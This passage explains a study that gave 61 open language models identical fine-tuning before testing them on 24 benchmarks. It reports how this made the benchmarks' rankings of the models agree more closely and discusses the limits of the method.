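In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested how much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in how models were prepared for them. A model may do well on a benchmark because its developer happened to train it on similar questions. To remove this advantage, they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it.

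They used 61 openly available models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and each had at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of every model on the training questions and tested it on separate ones, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

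| Measure | Original models | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average ranking agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a rise from 0.52 to 0.76 means the benchmarks rank 88% of model pairs in the same order instead of 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

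The score matrix also came closer to having a single dimension, as the first component's share of the variance rose from 70% before the fine-tuning to 86% afterwards. The wide range of model sizes helps explain why the first component was so large to begin with, but the same models appear in both columns, so the range can't easily explain the increase.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had created the agreement by making the models more alike. They ranked the original models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among models without instruction tuning, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. So the fine-tuned rankings reflect something that was already present in these models. Among instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, probably because instruction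 tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

The experiment is good evidence that some of the smaller factors in benchmark scores reflect preparation rather than lasting differences in ability. It also offers a way to investigate an alpha. If the alpha comes from training aimed at one benchmark, it should shrink when all models get the same preparation. But fine-tuning can teach a skill that the weaker models lacked, so a smaller alpha wouldn't prove that the original advantage was superficial. An alpha caused by leaked test answers could remain, because the other models' extra training doesn't include those answers.

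The results support the deep world in one respect, because models that learned more from the training data for one task usually did better on the others too. Zhang and colleagues call this a model's potential, and it rises with the computation used in training. But they trained each model separately for each benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning one task improves another. A contingent world in which larger models are better at learning every separate skill would give similar results.

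The benchmarks were also favourable to the method. Most were multiple-choice tests, and Zhang and colleagues excluded six candidate benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Nobody has published the same experiment on the leading commercial models and long agentic tasks. Some developers make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.
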